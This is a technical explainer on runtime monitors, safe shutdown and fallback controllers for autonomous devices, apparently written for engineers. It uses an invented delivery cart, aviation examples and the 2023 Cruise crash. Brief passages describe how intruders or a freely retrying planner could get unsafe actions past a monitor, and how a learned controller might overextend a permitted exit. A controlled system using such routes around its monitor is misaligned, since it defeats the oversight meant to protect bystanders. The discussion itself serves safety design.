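# Runtime monitors, safe shutdown and self-repair for autonomous devices, and why they should be isolated from the system they supervise

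## What monitors, safe shutdown and self-repair do in an autonomous device

An autonomous device, such as a delivery robot, drone or driverless car, senses its surroundings and chooses and carries out its own movements without a person commanding each one. The software that normally runs the device is its *primary controller*. It is usually large, and a growing part of it consists of learned models, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can check such software completely, so designers add simpler mechanisms around it. Monitoring detects that the device is nearing danger, shutdown or a handover to a simpler controller limits the harm, and repair puts the device back into service.

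A device can have a monitor, safe shutdown or self-repair without having the others. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016 that shows why this matters. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, flying nearby, called three times over the radio for the student to recover. The danger had been detected, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system, less than two years in service on those jets, saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in that case was a human, but engineers now put the same arrangement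 around learned software.

### Why nobody can fully verify the primary controller

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its stated requirements. (Validation is the separate question of whether those requirements are the right ones.) The requirements can be severe. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation demands strict evidence of safety against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone will not provide that evidence, because a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and a change to the software would put the earlier results in doubt.

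The alternative is to prove what a network can output. Programs called neural-network verifiers calculate this over a whole range of inputs at once, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still describes the task as "an open problem". The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The one for detecting aircraft collisions has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The team that proposed the test for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, cut the models down to two or three layers so that verifiers could check them, and these smaller models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

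Network size is probably a lesser difficulty than specifying what to prove. For those image networks, the property to be verified is that small changes to the pixels will not change the label, which is very different from "this robot will not hit anyone". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events, whereas a network works on pixels and internal numbers. The large general-purpose models now entering robots also give variable outputs to open-ended requests, which makes it hard even to define a correct answer. The same paper reports successes with smaller systems, including the verification of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. The claim that full verification fails therefore applies only to large controllers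 in open surroundings. Better provers will raise the size limit but will not by themselves supply the missing specification.

A separate safety mechanism lets designers concentrate their verification on a small component. Hobbs and colleagues observe that checking this component does not get harder as the primary controller grows, and that nobody has to repeat the check when the primary controller changes. They caution that although the mechanism adds confidence, designers still need some grounds for trusting the primary controller.

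### One event, from detection to repair

The example here is an invented delivery robot, *the cart*. It weighs 400 kg, has a top speed of 3 m/s (a jogging pace), and uses a learned planner as its primary controller. It receives maps, software updates and help from a remote operator over a network link. At full speed it has 1,800 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of an adult who has fallen two and a half metres.

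The cart is travelling along a pavement at full speed when a person in a dark coat stops in front of it. The planner classifies the coat as a shadow and keeps steering straight. It registers no error because it calculates that the path is clear.

The *monitor* watches the device and decides whether the primary controller may keep control. On the cart, it reads the distance ahead from a range sensor, independently of the planner's picture of the scene, and compares it with the distance the cart needs to stop. If the brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s every second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop from full speed. Its designers have set the limit at 3.5 metres to allow for delay and a margin. When the reading falls to 3.5 metres, the monitor *trips*, meaning that it stops the device or, as here, hands control to the *fallback controller*, a simple, well-tested controller that on the cart only cuts the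 motors and applies the brakes. If that takes a tenth of a second, the cart rolls another 0.3 metres before braking and stops a little under a metre from the person. It is now in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

The monitor has to act well before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid it. The *safe set* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the device out of danger, and a trip is useful only while the device is inside it. A cart moving at 3 m/s one metre from a person is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. At 0.5 m/s it would be well inside, because it could stop within about six centimetres.

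The monitor can make a *false trip*, where the cart brakes for something harmless like a plastic bag blowing past, or a *missed detection*, where the sensor's beam passes over a small child's head and the cart drives on. A limit longer than 3.5 metres would give more warning of real obstacles but also stop the cart unnecessarily more often.

Other common safeguards would not have caught the problem with the dark coat. A *watchdog timer* is a separate timer that resets or stops a computer unless it receives a regular signal. It catches a frozen computer, but the cart's planner was running on schedule and would have sent the signal on time. A *proof test* periodically checks that a rarely used safety function still works. It catches a different kind of fault, such as brakes that seized months ago and have not been needed since.

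The cart is a *fail-safe* device, meaning that it goes to a safe state when a fault occurs. Some machines cannot reach a safe state just by halting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Stopping such a device at once would be dangerous, so it has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working at a reduced level.

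The stopped cart is harmless, but it can't do its job and is probably in somebody's way. Repair might mean saving a record of the event, restarting the planner from a clean stored copy, checking the sensors and then asking for permission to move. The survey recommends that a robot resume only once the original condition is resolved and its authority to act has been renewed, and that designers limit the number of automatic attempts. These precautions matter because a restart fixes a planner with corrupted memory but not one that classifies dark coats as shadows. With that defect, the restarted cart would head towards the same person again, and the monitor would presumably have to stop it each time. Fixing the defect takes a corrected planner, which somebody has to write or train elsewhere and deliver to the cart, most conveniently over the network link.

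### Faults, attacks and two kinds of separation

The failures so far have been *faults*, which are defects or breakdowns with no intent behind them, such as a loose wire, a flipped bit in memory or a gap in the training data. An *attack* is the work of an adversary who adapts. If an intruder came in through the network link and steered the cart at the person in the coat, the first few metres would look exactly the same as they would in a fault. But an intruder who finds the monitor in the way will then try to switch it off, raise its limits or feed it false distances.

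If two parts break down independently, each on one day in a thousand, both will be broken on about one day in a million. That estimate doesn't hold against an adversary, who can make both fail at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists some ways to do this: spoofed sensor signals that corrupt the robot's estimate of its own state, floods of traffic that delay protective functions, and stolen credentials that give access to physical controls.

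A planner can also get a dangerous action past a monitor without intending to, simply by retrying. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that tests each proposed action and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5% of the time. Many planners try again whenever the monitor refuses. If every proposal is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Their remedy is for the monitor to work out a whole set of permitted actions and control the chance that the set contains any dangerous one, so that retrying does not raise the risk. Designers should therefore take some of the same precautions with a planner that can retry freely as they would against an intruder.

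Two properties of the monitor follow from the distinction, and people often conflate them as "isolation". *Independence* means that a fault in the primary controller does not also disable the monitor. A *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables two components at once, defeats independence. According to the robot survey, sensors that look separate may share a clock, a processor or a power supply. *Tamper isolation* means that someone who controls the primary controller or the network cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

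A monitor can be isolated from the planner's faults without being protected from tampering, and vice versa. If the cart's monitor has its own processor, battery and range sensor but accepts new settings over the network without checking who sent them, no breakdown in the planner will disable it, but an intruder can set its limit to zero. If the monitor instead runs on a chip that nobody can reprogram and is wired directly to the brakes, but shares the planner's power supply, an intruder can't rewrite it. However, if that supply fails, the planner and monitor both stop working, and the cart keeps moving if its brakes need power to close.

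Wan and colleagues show how much a safety guarantee can depend on the second property. They prove an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation that holds even if an adversary replaces the primary controller while the device is running. The proof assumes that designers have certified a fallback in advance and that the controller can reach the motors only through the monitor. A particular cart's wiring and access controls have to enforce that last condition, because the proof cannot establish it.

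### Where the arrangement came from

The oldest precursors of these monitors are mechanical interlocks, such as a guard that must be shut before a press will move, and protective devices like the circuit breaker. Watchdog timers came with computers. In the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, a circuit called the Night Watchman forced a restart if the running program failed to check a certain register often enough. *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (Copps, 1968) explains that the restart cleared the commands to the engine and thrusters, then rebuilt the work in progress without relying on anything left in the central processor, an early form of self-repair. In nuclear power, separation became a requirement. *Item A-47*, from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how a reactor's control systems hold temperature and pressure within limits, while separate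 protection systems shut the reactor down when readings pass those limits. According to the NRC, concern about common-cause failures led the American authorities to ask reactor makers for a systematic review in 1969, and final design criteria followed in 1971. One criterion, as summarized in the NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), requires that a protection system still meet all its own requirements after any single control component fails. Another requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is disconnected.

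The cart's monitor descends directly from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one and switches between them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down. The standard defence was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this doesn't protect against design errors because every copy contains the same ones. Simplex was meant to let a plant try new software safely, with the trusted controller taking over if the new software failed.

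Separation also has drawbacks. Simplex made it safe to update the untrusted controller, but if a designer seals the cart's monitor off from every network to keep out intruders, nobody can correct it remotely, and an error in the monitor stays there until a technician visits. Remote engineers may be unable to tell why the cart stopped, and a remote operator may be unable to clear a false trip that has left it across a doorway. A second sensor and a second power supply cost money and can also break down. Designers therefore have to decide how much separation is worth paying for, and whether to spend first on independence or on tamper isolation.

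## Choosing the safe state and the time allowed to reach it

When the cart met the person in the dark coat, its safe state was easy to name: stationary, with the brakes on. That would be a bad choice if the planner froze while the cart was halfway across a road. Designers therefore take the hazards one at a time. For each, they ask in what condition the device could wait, for an hour if necessary, without hurting anyone, and how long it has to get there. The cart's list might begin like this:

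| Hazard | Safe state | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person stands in the cart's path | Stationary, brakes on | About two seconds at full speed |
| The planner freezes halfway across a road | On a kerb, out of the traffic | A few seconds, until the next vehicle arrives |
| The brakes lose power on a 1-in-12 ramp | Wheels clamped | Half a second, in which the cart rolls about 10 cm |
| The battery overheats | Stationary in the open, away from doors and people | Perhaps a minute |
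| The cart has hit something | Stationary until a check shows that nobody is underneath | None: it should not move again |

The list shows what the fallback controller must be able to do. The cart's fallback controller can only cut the motors and apply the brakes, so it cannot get the cart off a road. The designers must either give the controller enough steering and sensing to finish a crossing, which makes it harder to verify, or keep the cart off roads.

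### How far the cart travels before it stops

The earlier figures for the cart, braking at 2 m/s² after a tenth of a second, suit a dry pavement and new brakes. The monitor also has to work on the worst day the cart will go out, so the designer should use the weakest braking and the longest delay that could realistically occur together. Suppose these are 1.5 m/s², on wet leaves with a full load, and 0.3 seconds. The delay might consist of 0.1 seconds until the range sensor's next scan, 0.05 seconds for the monitor's calculation and 0.15 seconds for the brakes to close. The cart keeps its full speed *v* during the delay and then slows at the rate *a*:

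distance = *v* × delay + *v*² / 2*a* = 3 × 0.3 + 3² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 m

The monitor must therefore detect people more than 3.9 metres away. The earlier limit of 3.5 metres was too short, because on wet leaves the cart would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reached the person.

Slowing down greatly shortens the stopping distance because the braking part of it depends on the square of the speed. At 1.5 m/s the total is 1.2 metres. The designer can also use the formula to find the highest safe speed for a given distance. If people can step out of a doorway two metres ahead, no monitor can stop the cart in time from full speed, but it can from 2 m/s, so the designer should impose that limit beside doorways.

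The calculation assumes the person stands still. The stop takes 2.3 seconds in all, and someone walking towards the cart at 1.4 m/s covers another 3.2 metres in that time. The sensor needs a range of about 7.1 metres for the cart to stop before they meet.

The formula also gives the edge of the cart's safe set. The cart is inside the set whenever the clear distance ahead is at least 0.3*v* + *v*²/3. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safe set depends on what the controller can make the device do. Worn brakes therefore shrink the set even though the monitor hasn't changed. If the monitor is still set for braking at 1.5 m/s² when the brakes can manage only 1 m/s², it will trip too late for the cart to stop within the clear distance.

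### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders use three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

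Cutting power at once may not be the safest choice, because it gives up control of how the machine comes to rest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety electronics have a fault, conditions in which a controlled stop should not be relied on.

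Modern motor drives usually make a category 0 stop with *safe torque off*, a function that prevents the drive from producing any turning force in the motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that it does this without disconnecting the supply voltage, which saves parts and shortens the response. Schneider Electric describes the function as a way to prevent an unintended start. A motor that is already turning coasts to a stop, because the function removes torque without braking. If rolling friction alone slowed the cart by 0.2 m/s every second, the cart would coast for more than 22 metres from full speed.

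The cart therefore also needs brakes, preferably ones that springs apply and electricity releases, so that they engage if the power fails. Its designers could then respond to the person in the coat with a category 1 stop, in which the motors slow the cart smoothly before the power goes off and the springs hold it. They would reserve category 0 for when the cart fails to slow as expected. This fits the drive maker Kollmorgen's rule that a category 0 stop must have priority and work in every operating mode.

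*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for stopping in danger but restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode, presumably because a motor that still has power can move again if its controller malfunctions. This restriction is sensible for most machines, but it causes problems for robots that need power to stay upright.

### When cutting the power is itself dangerous

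A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled like a stiff rod from a lean of five degrees, its head would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds at roughly 7 m/s. A real robot would bend at the joints, but someone standing beside it would still have little time to get away.

The robot's safe state is probably a crouch or a sitting position that it can hold without power, which makes the stop a long category 1 stop. To get there, the robot needs working motors, a charged battery and a controller that can balance, so its fallback controller has to be far more capable than the cart's. Standing still under power is quicker, but it is a category 2 stop, which wenglor rules out when there is danger. If the fault is in the balancing itself, the robot may have no safe state that it can reach. Its designers can then only soften the fall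 and keep people out of the way.

Existing standards give little help with robots that must actively balance. The engineering society IEEE (2025) studied the standards humanoids will need and found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable at rest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for balancing robots. According to the original proposal to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

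The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". By mid-2026, ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft, an early version that the committee reviews before a wider vote. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account from a company in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the finished standard will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

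China may go further by making its rules compulsory. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the industry ministry was seeking comments from December 3 to 9 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety standards. Designers cannot yet build to these standards because they are still only planned.

A drone has no resting state in the air. If it loses power 30 metres up, it falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. It can hover only while the battery lasts and it can determine its position. Its safe state is on the ground, in a place where it will not land on anyone, and it has to keep enough energy to get there. If it is 30 metres up and a kilometre from its landing site, flies home at 10 m/s and descends at 2 m/s, it needs 100 seconds for the flight and 15 for the descent. The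 monitor must therefore trip while the battery still holds at least 115 seconds of flight, plus a reserve for headwinds. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to fly home, and its best remaining option might be to descend where it is. Designers should therefore rank several safe states and check which of them the device can still reach.

### What driverless cars mean by a minimal risk condition

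A car can stop with its power off and stay upright, but it may be hit from behind if it stops in a live traffic lane. Automated driving engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. The definition requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available, and J3016 states that safety is outside its scope.

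In practice a car needs several such conditions. In documents filed with a California regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states" by how much driving ability remained. A car with a harmless fault could finish its shift, and one with a tolerable fault in a safety system could finish its trip and return for repair. A car with a more serious malfunction pulled over at the roadside. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places like intersections, and if it had lost all of it, it stopped quickly in its lane.

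Under this scheme, the cars with the worst faults stop in the worst places. This is hard to avoid, because a car with a severe fault may no longer be able to drive to a better place. But the ranking covers only the car's condition and leaves out what is around or underneath it, an omission that mattered in October 2023.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise filed two investigations of what followed, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with officials and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

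The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its part in the accident would have ended if it had stayed there, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced this second movement to the software's error in locating the first impact on the car. The software estimated the point of impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was then so close to the car that its lidars (laser range sensors) could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, but would have made an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in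 the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on to find a better one.

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a check unrelated to pedestrians. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one front wheel began to spin and a rear wheel's motion no longer matched that of the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them.

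Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a watchdog timer would not have detected a problem. The car carried out the manoeuvre its designers intended for a side impact. Koopman calls such defects functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system worked as built but was not equipped for the situation.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first collision. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had called for braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed about 6.5 metres ahead. The car braked about half a second later than that. Exponent still concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the car physically had enough time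 to stop, and adds that it had been tracking her as she stood in the Nissan's path and could have recognised the danger earlier. The dispute matters much less for the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, said that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. Cruise has since ceased operations, so nobody will learn from road use how well the update works in other crashes.

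A stop routine needs its own check of the situation before it moves the device. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. In this crash the staff connected within about five seconds, while the car was already pulling over. Waiting can block traffic. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked San Francisco streets and emergency crews before, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. But a few minutes of blocked traffic seems minor after a collision with an object that the car had to treat as a possible person.

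This is one crash, described in a technical report that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, so it cannot show how often stop routines go wrong. It does suggest a distinction between braking, which takes energy out of a moving device, and pulling over, retreating or landing, which require further movement. A monitor can usually order braking on little evidence. Before ordering any further movement, it should have evidence that the space is clear, preferably from a sensor other than the one whose error may have led to the stop. On the cart, a pressure strip around the base and a measurement of the load on each wheel could provide this evidence. If either suggests that something is underneath, the cart stays where it is and calls for help.

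### Who may order a stop, and what happens to the task

People, as well as the monitor, need to be able to stop the cart. They include a bystander who sees a child's coat caught in the wheel, the owner, and a remote operator, whose order may arrive late or not at all if the link is poor. Whatever the law requires, it makes sense to let many people stop the cart but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while a mistaken restart can injure someone. Kollmorgen's rules for machines similarly give stop functions priority over start functions and require that resetting a stop must not create a hazard.

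The argument is weaker where stopping is dangerous. If a stranger presses a button that cuts the power to a humanoid robot on a staircase, the robot falls on whoever is below. On such devices, the button should probably start a routine, chosen by the fallback controller, that brings the device to the nearest safe state. Trained staff would still find a separate power cutoff useful when that routine has failed.

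Someone may withdraw a device's permission to carry on even when nothing is wrong with it. For example, a customer may cancel a delivery, or a city may close the pavement to robots at six o'clock. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) separates this from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Stopping at once may also create a new danger, as when a robot halts with a heavy part halfway into a machine. Gill-Lakhowal proposes defining approved exit states in advance, so that the robot does not have to work out for itself what to do when permission ends.

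Suppose the cart's fallback controller is designed to cross roads, and the permission ends when the cart is five metres into a seven-metre crossing. At 1.5 m/s it can reach the far kerb in a little over a second, whereas going back would take more than three and would need a sensor that covers the rear. It should therefore finish the crossing but not continue the delivery. One metre into the road, it should retreat if the way behind is clear, and on the pavement it should stop. The cart should move only as far as it must to reach the nearest approved exit state. If the monitor detects a person on the way there, the monitor's trip takes priority over reaching that state.

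Something other than the primary controller should decide when the exit is complete. A learned planner allowed to "finish safely" could count the rest of the delivery as part of finishing, either because its training was flawed or because an intruder controls it. The monitor can prevent this by setting a time limit and a boundary for the exit, and by handing control to the fallback controller if the planner exceeds either. If the owner withdrew permission because of a suspected intrusion, the fallback controller should carry out the exit from the start.

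Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing these arrangements by withdrawing permission at random points in a task and comparing the robot's response with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. The cart's stopping calculation should include this delay, because each extra tenth of a second at full speed adds 30 centimetres to the stopping distance.

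## Building the monitor and the fallback controller

After choosing a safe state and working out how long the cart needs to reach it, the designers need a mechanism that gets it there in time. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture. Ten times a second, whenever the range sensor completes a scan, a cart built this way would go through four steps:

1. The primary controller, here the learned planner, proposes a command, such as holding 3 m/s and steering two degrees left.
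2. The fallback controller works out its own command from the sensor readings, so that one is always ready.
3. The monitor predicts where the planner's command would put the cart by the next scan, and checks whether the fallback controller could still stop it in time from there.
4. A switch sends the planner's command to the motors if the check succeeds, and the fallback controller's command if it fails.

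The monitor checks whether the device will still be recoverable after carrying out the planner's command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* by comparing control with sorting a list. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They can let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then quickly check that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Steering commands often can't be checked this way, because nobody can say for certain whether two degrees left is correct. Sha's rule is therefore to reject any command that might make the device unrecoverable and allow all others.

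The fallback controller therefore doesn't have to do the primary controller's job. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes skilled behaviour but is allowed to move the machine only under certain conditions. The cart's fallback controller can only brake, while the second controller on the Boeing 777 can fly the aircraft, using control laws developed for the older 747. Sha counts these laws as simple because engineers had more than 25 years of experience with them. The newer, more complex controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region that the older one can handle.

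If a simple controller could do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues advise running it alone, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

### Why one simple fallback beats several complex versions

A team with a fixed budget could instead write several versions of the complex program and let them vote, or spend everything on making one version as good as possible. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Sha's work, compares these options using three assumptions. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

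R = exp(−*kCt*/*E*)

where R is the probability that the software runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity does as much harm as halving the effort.

*Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017), a set of slides from a related University of Illinois course, gives the example of a program that runs for ten years on average before it fails. With complexity and effort both set to 1, *k* is 0.1 per year. The first two results below come from the slides, and the third applies the same formula to a fallback program one-tenth as complex.

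| How the team spends the same total budget | Chance of getting through one year |
| --- | --- |
| One complex program | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote, with a third of the budget each | 83.3% |
| One complex program and one simple fallback, with half each | 99.6% |

Voting lowers reliability here because each program gets only a third of the effort, which cuts its chance of lasting the year to 74%. Even when every version gets the full effort, voting helps only for a while. After one year, three such versions have a 97.5% chance of still producing a correct majority, but after 15 years the chance is 13%, compared with 22% for one version alone. By then each version has probably failed, and a correct majority requires two that still work. A program with a simple fallback, each built with full effort, has an 89% chance of lasting 15 years.

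The comparison favours the fallback partly because "getting through" means that the device keeps doing its job in the first two rows, but may mean only that it stopped safely in the third. The formula is also an assumption about software rather than a measured law. The third row assumes that the monitor detects every failure of the complex program. If it detects only 95% of them, the chance of an unsafe failure within the year rises from about 0.4% to 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from failures the monitor misses, so further work on the fallback would do little good.

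The calculation for voting assumes that the versions fail independently, so it overstates the reliability of voting if all the programmers have misread the same requirement. Some industries still rely on diverse designs. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering work, notes that nuclear operators regard them as the established defence against software faults shared by identical copies. Simplex also uses diverse designs, one much more complex than the other. That difference seems particularly useful for learned software, because two networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

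The Illinois slides add the rule that a critical component may *use* a less reliable one but must not *depend* on it. For example, the cart's fallback controller could use the planner's map to choose a gentler place to stop, as long as it can still stop safely when the map is wrong, late or missing.

### The allowed set and the safe set

The monitor needs an exact description of the safe set to check whether the fallback controller can still keep the device safe. Hobbs and colleagues begin with the *allowed set*, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, so it still includes a cart moving at full speed one centimetre from a person. The safe set is a subset of the allowed set that is *forward invariant*, meaning that if a device starts inside it and follows the fallback controller, it never leaves.

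Their simplest example is a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a wall. Its position *x*₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, its speed towards the wall is *x*₂, and its strongest braking is 1 m/s². The vehicle is in the allowed set while *x*₁ is not above zero. Stopping from speed *x*₂ takes a distance of *x*₂²/2, which must not exceed the distance left, −*x*₁. Multiplying both by two gives the condition for the safe set when the vehicle is moving towards the wall:

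*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0

When the vehicle is two metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s, *h* = 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, so it is safe. At 2.1 m/s, *h* = 4 − 4.41 = −0.41. The vehicle hasn't hit anything yet, but even at full braking it will reach the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The highest safe speed at that distance is 2 m/s.

*h* is a safety margin. Full braking leaves it unchanged because the losses of distance and speed cancel out, which is why the set is forward invariant. A vehicle that brakes fully from 1.5 m/s still has a margin of 1.75 when it comes to rest, 0.875 metres from the wall. Braking less than fully reduces the margin. For the cart, the corresponding margin is the clear distance minus the total stopping distance, 0.3*v* + *v*²/3.

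The fallback controller should take over when the margin falls to a small positive threshold. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial prints the inequality for this condition the wrong way round. Implemented as printed, it would run the fallback controller when the margin was large and switch it off when the margin was small. The accompanying explanation makes clear that they intend the opposite.

A threshold of exactly zero would be too low because the monitor checks only at intervals. Instead of raising the threshold, the monitor can test the state that the next command would produce, as in the cart's third step. Hobbs and colleagues simulate a vehicle that starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall and whose primary controller always commands full acceleration. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. Based on these numbers, it should let the vehicle accelerate for 1.3 seconds, because one more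 step would make the margin negative. The vehicle is then moving at 1.3 m/s with 0.905 metres left. If the fallback controller keeps control, it stops the vehicle six centimetres from the wall.

Slower checking requires more room. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider a drone flying towards an oncoming aircraft, with a fallback controller that moves the drone sideways. If the two must stay a distance *D* apart, the sideways acceleration is *A* and neither flies faster than *V*, the fallback controller must take over while the gap is still at least

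*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*))

where τ is the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by *D*, and 2*V* is the fastest speed at which the two can approach each other. With a separation of 10 metres, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a top speed of 10 m/s, the gap has to be 52 metres if the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and 70 metres if it checks once a second. Slagel and colleagues developed their proofs in a program that checks each logical step. The proofs treat the primary controller as a black box, so they still hold if somebody replaces it. In another example, they discovered an upper limit on the checking interval only when they tried to complete the proof.

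### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating the stop

The safe set in the wall example has a formula, so the monitor only has to put two numbers into it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the explicit approach. It needs little computing power on board, but calculating the set in advance becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The usual methods also tend to produce a set that is too small, so the monitor would trip in many states from which the fallback controller could have recovered.

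In the implicit approach, the monitor simulates the fallback controller while the device is running, starting from the state that the planner's command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated device stays in the allowed set throughout and ends in a state that designers already know to be permanently safe. For the cart, that state could be standing still with the brakes on. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its simulation could end in an obstacle-free circle that it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's could end in a safe orbit.

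Simulation copes better with change than an explicit safe set does. If the cart takes on a heavy load, the monitor can put a new braking figure into its simulation, but the set might need recalculating. However, predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. A simulation also checks only separate moments. If these are a tenth of a second apart, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels a metre between them, so the simulation could miss a thin branch. Designers can check more points or enlarge every obstacle slightly. They can also combine the approaches by ending the simulated manoeuvre when it reaches a safe set calculated in advance, which happens sooner if the set is larger.

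Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put Simplex around neural-network controllers on two real machines, a Furuta pendulum and a small rover with a camera and a laser range sensor. The pendulum, in which a rotating arm balances a pole, is simple enough for standard control theory to give a region from which the fallback controller will bring the pole upright. The monitor switches to that controller before the pole leaves the region. The rover's surroundings were too varied for equations to cover every danger, so its monitor used a safety envelope of limits such as top speed and distance from obstacles. They report that Simplex contained the networks' unsafe behaviour on both machines. The rover's assurance seems weaker, however, because the states within its limits are known to be safe only if somebody has shown that the fallback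 controller can stop the rover from every one of them.

### Switching controllers or correcting commands

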